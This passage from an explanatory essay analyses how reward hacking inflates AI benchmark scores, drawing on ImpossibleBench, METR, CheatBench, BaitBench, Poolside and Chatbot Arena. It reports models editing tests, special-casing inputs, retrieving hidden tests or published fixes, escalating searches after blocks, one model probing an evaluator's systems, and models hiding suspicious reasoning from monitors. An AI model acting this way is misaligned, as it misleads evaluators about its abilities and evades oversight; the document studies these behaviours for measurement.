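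The Dreadnode experiment works as a rough rerun, although its instructions discouraged the shortcut without closing it. The original pass rate was 41.5%, and clean passes under the two instructions were 36.0% and 34.4%. The estimated inflation is therefore about five to seven points, with a margin of error of about four points either side. This is less than half the estimate from the traces alone. Kouremetis and colleagues found that the outcome of an exercise changed between conditions 18.9% of the time even when no cheating occurred. A severe warning might also deter models from legitimate research, which would lower the comparison score and make the inflation look larger.

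Closing a shortcut completely can have the same side effect. Cutting off the internet removes documentation as well as published answers, so the drop in score reflects both losses. A narrower block is better. NIST describes a test in which Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked only Hugging Face, where many benchmarks store their questions and answers. Performance fell by about 15%, though that figure probably applies only to the affected questions. Kouremetis and colleagues seem to cite the same study, in which agents found the answers online for about 3% of questions. A fall of 15 points on those questions would lower the overall score by less than half a point.

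Evaluators can also rerun only the flagged tasks, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp. Counting all 11 flagged solutions as failures would have lowered the score almost four times as much as the rerun did.

### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest passes impossible, so an auditor doesn't have to decide whether each pass was honest, as with ordinary tasks. It changes the tests in two existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written description. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while an altered test requires the function to report that 7 isn't prime.

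The researchers made two kinds of change. A "one-off" change replaces the expected result in a single test. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so no ordinary function can pass both. They instructed the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A model that passes has therefore disobeyed these instructions, perhaps by editing the tests or by writing code that treats the tested input as a special case, so the ideal score is 0%.

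GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are shorter and self-contained. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models are from 2025.

A score above zero measures how often a model takes a shortcut that works when it can't succeed honestly. It doesn't measure score inflation, because on an ordinary benchmark the model solves many tasks honestly and has less reason to cheat. It is closer to *h*, the chance that the system gets credit for a task it hasn't solved. But *h* depends on the experimental conditions. In the main experiments, the models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. When the researchers hid the tests, as the original SWE-bench does, the cheating rate fell almost to zero. GPT-5's 76% therefore isn't evidence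 that its ordinary SWE-bench score was inflated by a similar amount.

The wording of the instructions also has a large effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, letting the model end the task by asking for human help lowered the rate more than strict wording did. This option cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. The score therefore depends on the instructions and the harness as well as the model.

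Some altered tasks may still be possible. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the developers' original fix and an empty patch through the altered tests and removed any task that either one passed. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions, so a rate as low as 2.9% could partly reflect faulty tasks. The check can also miss a one-off change that fits another reasonable reading of the description. OpenAI's audit found that SWE-bench descriptions often leave details open.

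Impossible tasks are also useful for testing detectors, since every pass is a known shortcut. Language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor that catches 42% to 65% of shortcuts flags 10% of runs and raises no false alarms, the true share of runs with shortcuts is between 15% and 24%.

AISI once accidentally made an exercise impossible by misconfiguring it, and one model kept trying to solve it. Help Net Security reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

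### Failing, dropping or crediting the cheated runs

Once auditors have identified the cheated runs, they have to decide how to count them. Suppose 100 runs produce 50 clean passes, 20 cheated passes and 30 failures. Counting the cheated passes as failures gives a score of 50%, dropping them gives 62.5% (50 out of 80), and counting them as passes gives 70%.

The choice depends on what the system would have done without the shortcut. If it would have solved a share *r* of the 20 tasks honestly, its score would have been

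50 + 20*r*

Counting the cheated runs as failures assumes that *r* is 0, and counting them as passes assumes that it is 1. Dropping them assumes that the system would have done as well on those tasks as on the other 80, which makes *r* 0.625. That value is too high if systems cheat mainly on tasks that are hard for them.

The available reruns suggest that *r* is often well above zero. In Anthropic's BrowseComp rerun it was 8/11, or 73%. In the Dreadnode study, clean passes rose from 132 without an instruction to 174 with the severe one, over the same number of attempts. If the 42 extra passes all came from the 78 exercises that models had passed by cheating, *r* was about 54%. These systems' ability therefore lies between the score that counts cheated runs as failures and the score that counts them as passes.

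Dropping cheated runs also requires deciding whether to drop the ones that failed. In the Dreadnode data, models tried to cheat in 167 of the 506 runs without an instruction, and 89 of those 167 runs failed anyway. Removing only the cheated passes gives a score of 30.8%, while removing every run with a cheating attempt gives 38.9%.

The counting rule made a very large difference when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. For example, the model obtained information about hidden tests on one task and source code that described the expected answer on another.

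| Cheated runs | Score in the 100-run example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 50% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The system would have failed all of them |
| Dropped | 62.5% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | It would have done as well as on the other runs |
| Credited | 70% | Over 270 hours | It would have passed all of them |

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes multiplies that estimate by at least 24, whereas in the 100-run example it multiplies the score by only 1.4. The effect is larger here because a time horizon is the task length at which the curve of success rate against task length crosses 50%. Suppose the success rate falls by five percentage points each time the task length doubles. If counting the cheated runs as successes adds 20 points at every length,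 the horizon increases by four doublings, or a factor of 16. It increases even more if the cheating happened mostly on long tasks, because counting those runs as successes also flattens the curve.

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Dropping the cheated runs left several of the informative long tasks with no data, so the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

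The cautious way to count cheated runs depends on what the score is for. A company advertising its model's abilities should count them as failures to avoid overstating those abilities. In a test of dangerous skills, the same rule could hide an ability that the model has but didn't need to use, so evaluators should also report a score that counts cheated runs as successes. The gap between the two scores shows how much the result depends on the counting rule, and rerunning the flagged tasks with the shortcut closed can narrow it.

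### Is it cheating to look up a solution?

These counts all depend on which runs the auditor classifies as cheating, and auditors disagree about runs in which the agent searched the web with tools the test provided. When they received no instruction, the models in the Dreadnode study were free to use every tool, including web search. The researchers still counted a search for a published solution as cheating, but not a search for general techniques or documentation.

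If looking up solutions were allowed, the share of runs with a cheating attempt would fall from 33.0% to 3.0%. Only 15 of the 167 runs with an attempt involved anything other than web search, such as looking through the test's own files for the flag.

The published definitions differ on whether looking up a solution is cheating when no rule forbids it. METR's covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows, so it would probably not cover such a search. AISI's covers actions that are out of scope or explicitly disallowed, and also workarounds that the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit", so people could disagree about whether it covers the search. NIST's depends on what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a rule or knew that it was doing something wrong. Under NIST's definition, looking up the solution is cheating if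 the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could break into the system on its own.

Evaluators can resolve part of the disagreement by judging the model's conduct separately from what its score means. It's hard to call it misconduct when a model uses a search tool that it was free to use. The runs in which researchers told models not to cheat give better evidence of misconduct, because models still tried to cheat in 18.6% and 8.5% of cases. In eight of those runs, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Permission doesn't change what the score means, because a pass from a published walkthrough is equally poor evidence of hacking skill either way. NIST adds that such passes make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that keep to the spirit of the task.

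The same question affects the 67.0% for Frontier Science. Most of the flagged agents had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. Shao and colleagues call this a shortcut because they take the benchmark to test independent derivation. If the test is meant to include finding and using published work, the runs that only used the paper are legitimate, and most of the 51% pass rate is valid.

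## Why scores and capability separate under optimisation

The estimates so far describe systems at one moment. But developers train systems to score well and choose between versions by comparing scores, and both practices can change how much of a score comes from shortcuts. A score that tracks capability across ordinary systems may therefore stop tracking it once developers train or select systems to raise that score.

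Suppose that, across the systems on a leaderboard, the share of tasks truly solved has a standard deviation of 10 points and the credit gained from shortcuts has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two are independent and add up to the score, the correlation between score and ability is 0.96. Some years later, the leading systems are about equally able, with a standard deviation of 2 points, but their credit from shortcuts has a standard deviation of 8 points. The correlation on the same test is now 0.24.

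### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Singh, Nan and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this happens.

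Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a company tests ten equally able versions of a model and publishes the best result, that version came first by luck and will probably score lower if tested again.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. A model that rises from 20% to 60% on SWE-bench Verified has almost certainly become better at repairing software. But a model that used only the task descriptions and failed only the 82 problems in which OpenAI found faults would score 83.6%. The further a score rises above that level, the stronger the evidence that the model had information the task descriptions left out.

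Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't affect what it used to indicate. On an ordinary test, models that know more leave fewer questions blank, so a higher response rate suggests more knowledge. Telling a weak model to guess raises its response rate and its score without increasing its knowledge.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party learns how the score works and exploits it to pursue a different goal. A company does this when it tunes a special version of its model to the tastes of a leaderboard's voters. The agent that submitted a table of stored outputs instead of a C compiler arguably did it too.

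All four effects can distort the same score at once, and they need different remedies. Retesting the top scorer removes the effect of luck in the first test, but an agent that copied the answers the first time can copy them again.

### What makes a proxy hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the idea a precise form. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions. Let *J* be a policy's expected true reward and *J*′ its expected reward under the proxy. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies for which

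*J*′(second) > *J*′(first) and *J*(second) < *J*(first)

Moving from the first policy to the second improves the proxy but worsens the real result. Systems A and B in the opening comparison are such a pair, because B scored higher but actually solved fewer tasks.

Their main theorem is that if the set of policies contains an open set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Containing an open set means that, from some policy, small adjustments in every direction stay within the set. The set of all randomised policies meets this condition.

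Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so the true reward and the proxy reward each have a single direction of steepest increase. If those directions differ and the policy can move in any direction, some small change to the policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

This theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that training will find it or that the harm would be large. It also doesn't cover finite sets of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist. A leaderboard of ten fixed systems can rank all ten correctly despite flaws in its scoring, but the ranking may become wrong once developers adjust the systems in response to the scores.

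The definition also excludes some inflated scores. Suppose a model learns shortcuts that raise its score from 40% to 58% while its true ability stays at 40%. This isn't hacking under the definition, because the model's ability hasn't fallen, but the new score would still mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of ability.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this separation develops. Developers were training chatbots against reward models, which are networks that predict which answers people will prefer. To avoid paying for large numbers of human ratings, the researchers used one large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments and then optimised a chatbot against each proxy.

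The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The simplest method was best-of-*n*, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. For this method, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's answers. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-*n* equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.) The constant α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly it misleads. For reinforcement learning, the last *d* in the formula becomes log *d*.

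The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak comes at about 150 answers. Choosing from 16 answers gives 90% of the maximum gain, and choosing from 1,000 gives about 95%. Mild optimisation against a flawed proxy can therefore be worthwhile, and going somewhat past the peak loses little of the gain.

Larger proxies trained on more data had higher peaks. Coste and colleagues (2023) reduced the decline by training several reward models and using the lowest score among them. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model.

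Developers still train models against learned reward models, so over-optimisation of this kind remains a problem. Rogero describes how OpenAI used one to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned creatures such as goblins, and several models learned to mention them. In RLVR, by contrast, the grader is usually a program, and a single flaw in it can earn a large reward for any model that finds it. Scores and capability can then separate suddenly rather than gradually. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt saw this in simpler environments in 2022, where the true reward sometimes dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of capability. In the paired training runs with train puzzles, the two graders' rewards matched until about halfway through training.

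### Why harder tests look worse

Even without any optimisation, shortcuts make up a larger share of the credit on harder tests. With *p* as the chance that a system solves a task as intended and *h* as the chance that an unsolved task passes anyway, the share of passes that come from shortcuts is

(1 − *p*)*h* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*]

The table holds *h* at 0.10 and makes the test harder:

| *p* | Score | Share of passes from shortcuts | Points gained if *h* rises to 0.20 |
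|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 6% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 19% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 47% | 9 |

The system behaves the same way in every row. The share of its passes that comes from shortcuts rises from 1% on the easiest test to 19% when *p* is 0.3 only because it has more unsolved tasks on which to use them.

The last column shows why optimisation makes this worse. Raising *p* by 0.10 adds nine points on any of these tests. Raising *h* by the same amount adds only one point on the easiest test, so there is little to gain from learning shortcuts, but it adds nine on the hardest. Training and selection respond to the total score, so on hard tests they favour whichever of ability and shortcuts is easier to increase.

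In the audit by Ren and colleagues, the share of flagged solutions among the strongest models rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 26.3% on the hardest. Some or all of this rise could occur simply because models can solve fewer of the hard problems properly. Suppose that they hack a fixed share of the problems they can't solve, and that they can solve 40% of the hardest set. If they can solve 95% of the easy problems, the fixed share is 44%, which predicts 26% flagged on the hardest set and explains the whole rise. If they can solve only 90%, the fixed share is 22%, which predicts 13% and explains about half the rise. A small error in the estimated solve rate on easy problems therefore greatly changes how much of the rise this effect explains.

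A better test changes the difficulty but keeps the same shortcuts available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did this with 13 models that had to process data, investigate logs, speed up programs and reconstruct damaged records. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, and the median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23.

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
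|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate is the share of runs with a detected shortcut, whether or not it earned credit. It rose for all 13 models, and the average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%.

For the models that took shortcuts most often, the whole increase could come from there being more tasks they couldn't solve honestly. The rate for o3 grew by a factor of 1.7, as it would if the share of such tasks grew from, say, 20% to 33% and o3 remained equally likely to take a shortcut on each. This can't account for all of DeepSeek-V3's measured increase. It failed 22% of the standard tasks, so even failing every hard task would multiply that share by only 4.5. That would raise its exploit rate from 0.6%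 to 2.7%, but the measured rate was 3.9%. The increase was also too large for most of the other models that rarely took shortcuts on the standard tasks, which suggests that difficulty also made them more likely to take a shortcut when they couldn't solve a task. The evidence is weak, however, because the low rates come from very few runs, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-V3's 0.6% extends to 2.6%.

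The calculation also assumes that models take shortcuts only on tasks they would otherwise fail. In one of Thaman's examples, o3 copied precomputed answers from a file that the instructions didn't mention, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. It solved the same task honestly when it had no access to the file. A shortcut can therefore save effort even when the model could solve the task without it, and harder tasks leave more effort to save.

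### What raises and lowers *h*

Task difficulty affects how often a model needs a shortcut, but training also seems to affect how readily it takes one. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text. The developers then trained V3 mainly to imitate good examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. On Thaman's standard tasks, V3 used shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with gaps of 12 to 15 percentage points in all four kinds of task. R1-Zero also solved slightly more tasks, so failing more often doesn't explain its higher rate of shortcuts.

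The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because everything after the initial training differed. R1-Zero is also unusual because it was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the additional steps that most commercial models receive. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, in which developers had further trained the first model to make the second. In each pair, the model with more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks exploited its instructions 32% to 170% more often.

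The eight settings go well beyond code. One tests whether a customer-service agent, which must send every customer a link for rating the conversation, sends it less often to angry customers. Across the pairs, training raised the exploit rate by an average of 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. This fits the idea that models learn habits from flawed coding rewards, since much of their training consisted of mathematics and code. But part of the increase may come from greater general competence, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

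The environment affects how often models exploit shortcuts at least as much as training does. Thaman reran the tasks with stricter checks on each step, protected grading files and less access to unneeded files. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. So the models either could do the work without the shortcuts or had gained no credit from them. The 6.5% baseline is higher than the 4.6% average for the standard tasks, probably because it includes a different mix of runs, but the drop is too large for that to explain.

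### Does asking for honest work help?

If *h* depends on how a model interprets the task, clearer instructions should lower it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a common machine-learning job, in which an agent builds a program that predicts values in a table and tries to improve its score on a public test set. In one task, the shortcut is that the same customers or devices appear in both the training data and the public test set, so a program can look up their past values instead of predicting from their features. In another, the public test rows are near-copies of training rows. A hidden test set contains neither kind of overlap, so the lookup fails there.

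Seven agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Half of the runs included a rule against relying on leaked or duplicated data, and it made little difference:

| Agent | No rule | Rule against leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
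| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The average fell by 6.2 points, or by about three points if GPT-5.4 is excluded. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it had no effect (55.6% without the request and 56.3% with it).

The first column partly reflects how the researchers classify the behaviour. Nobody had told those agents that the program would have to work for new customers, and in many businesses the same customers return, so using their history is good practice. The second column is better evidence of shortcuts, because the rule excluded the method. Kimi K2.5's low rate is misleading because it often ran no experiments, and its rate was 46.8% in the runs where it did.

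Instructions worked much better in a second benchmark, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents assignments that imply honest work, such as a job interview or a drawing competition, and planted clues that led to forbidden material. Acting on a clue counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but finding one does not. The models' overall cheating rates across ten categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

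| Agent | Original prompt | "Do your own work" reminder | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |

An agent can follow the instruction in CheatBench by leaving a particular file alone, whereas in BaitBench it has to recognise that an ordinary-looking modelling choice is invalid and accept a lower score. Recognising the problem doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, though. Prasad and colleagues found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of it in at least 88% of their runs that both judges classed as reward hacking. The models also differ between the two studies, and newer ones may follow instructions better.

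The rates in CheatBench, like those in ImpossibleBench, are closer to *h* than to score inflation, because several of the tasks are impossible to pass honestly. In the jigsaw task, for example, the checker accepts only a planted number, not the true number of pieces.

These results are a poor basis for ranking developers, because the gaps between one company's models can be as large as those between companies. Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 46% against 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol had 72% against 47% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate also depends on the harness. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases in its developer's own harness and 96.6% in a general one. In a separate chess test, changing one sentence of the prompt so that the agent no longer had to beat the best chess programs cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 90% to 15%. A value of *h*, like a score, therefore applies only to a model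 in a particular harness with a particular prompt.

### A sudden gain during training

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, has described what the separation looked like from inside a training run. According to Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, a version of its Laguna M.1 model "leapt 20%" on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. (If the 20% means percentage points, the earlier score was about 44%. If it means a relative gain, it was about 53%.)

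The staff became suspicious because the model hadn't improved on other benchmarks. They found that the task environments still contained the projects' later history, and that the agent had learned to look up the official fixes there. After the staff removed the history, agents searched for the fixes on public code-hosting sites. When the staff blocked the main site, agents tried web archives and software registries. Telling agents not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but didn't end it.

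Adams and colleagues conclude that no change to the benchmark can prevent every shortcut while the agent has internet access, and that developers must also judge how an agent reached its result. That judgement can be difficult. In one case, an agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration without copying it, as a good programmer might.

The company doesn't report a score for the same model with the shortcuts closed, so we don't know how much they inflated its score. Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, measured the effect on other models in *Reward Hacking Is Swamping Model Intelligence Gains* (2026). An auditing agent judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Closing off the project history and restricting internet access lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that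 of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%.

About 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points came from runs that retrieved the fix, but its score fell by only 14 points when restrictions blocked access to the fix, so it recovered roughly three quarters of those 55 points by other means. The restrictions may also have removed useful documentation, in which case retrieving the fix inflated the score by less than 14 points.

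Leading models had passed 80% on this benchmark, although the faults that OpenAI found in its tasks should limit an honest solver to about 75% to 77%. The lower score of 73.0% without the fixes is below that limit. This suggests that models exceeded the limit partly by retrieving solutions that met the tests' unstated requirements.

### Choosing the best of many submissions

Developers can separate scores from capability without training a model, by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues analysed two million head-to-head contests from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and found that its organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

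Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 random errors is about two standard errors above zero on average, so the top-scoring version appears 20 points better than it is. In this rating system, a 20-point lead means winning 53% of the votes instead of half.

The organisers replied in 2025 that they publish a rating only for the model a company releases, and that the best of several versions may be the best model. This is a reasonable objection to explaining the top rating by luck alone. If the versions' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 appears about 28 points above average, and half of that lead is real. Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove the other half, which is luck.

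Fresh votes don't solve the whole problem, because companies can also learn from private testing what these particular voters like. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from Arena questions. The model may have become somewhat better at answering users' questions, but the researchers conclude that the leaderboard encourages companies to fit the Arena rather than improve their models generally. Companies also had very unequal access to the data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The organisers also didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

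Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its models appeared too rarely in the contests. They disclose this and also tested private versions themselves to measure the advantage. They recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. In the example with equally good versions, choosing from three instead of 27 would reduce the average inflation from 20 points to between eight and nine. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the inflation themselves.

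Keeping the best of many submissions can raise the score on a fixed test by luck alone. One BaitBench task asks agents to predict coin flips, so the expected accuracy without a shortcut is 50%. On the smallest version's public test, which has 20 rows, someone who submitted 100 sets of random guesses and kept the best would score about 77% on average. With the 20,000 rows of the largest version, the same strategy would score about 51%. A large test therefore protects well against selection by luck.

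### Can a proxy stay useful?

*h* can also fall in newer models. Ren and colleagues found fewer hacked solutions in newer versions of GPT and Gemini. On Thaman's standard tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took shortcuts in 3.9% of runs, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took none. In CheatBench, the average cheating rate across the nine categories that tested agents was 48.8% for Claude Opus 5 and about 11% for Opus 5.5.

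In other model families, the cheating rate rose or barely changed in later models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than later models from the same companies on matched CheatBench tasks. This was partly because the older models found fewer of the planted clues, but they also acted less often on the ones they found. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 cheated at almost the same rate.

Studies also disagree about whether more capable models take more shortcuts. According to Rogero, Cursor and ImpossibleBench both found that they generally do, except for GPT models in Cursor's study and Claude models in ImpossibleBench, while in SpecBench the more capable models hacked less. The simplest explanation is that a stronger model can find more shortcuts but needs fewer of them. Which effect is larger depends on the test and on what the developer trained the model to do.

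When developers train against shortcuts, the shortcut detector becomes part of the target, so Goodhart's law applies again. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid a training run after agents learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Rogero cites research in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning learned to hide it while still hacking. A fall in detected shortcuts is therefore more convincing when the detector was not used in training, as with an outside benchmark.

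A flawed proxy can also be useful for a limited time. OpenAI believes SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release in 2024, but stopped recommending it in 2026. An audit found faults in the replacement after only a few months. This is a reason to schedule audits in advance instead of waiting for suspiciously high scores. Scores from early in a benchmark's life are also often better evidence of capability than later ones, because developers have had less time to fit their systems to the benchmark.

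Hidden tests can keep scores useful for longer. In BaitBench's prediction tasks, the median gap in error between the public and hidden tests was 1.005 for runs that the judges classed as reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. But a hidden test works only while nobody uses its results to choose between versions. If a developer rejects every version with a large gap, the remaining versions will include some with shortcuts that work on both tests.

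Another safeguard is to compare several benchmarks with different weaknesses. Poolside noticed its problem this way, when one score jumped while the others stayed the same. The comparison would not have revealed the problem if the same shortcut had worked on all of them, and Poolside did find the same flaw in several related coding benchmarks.
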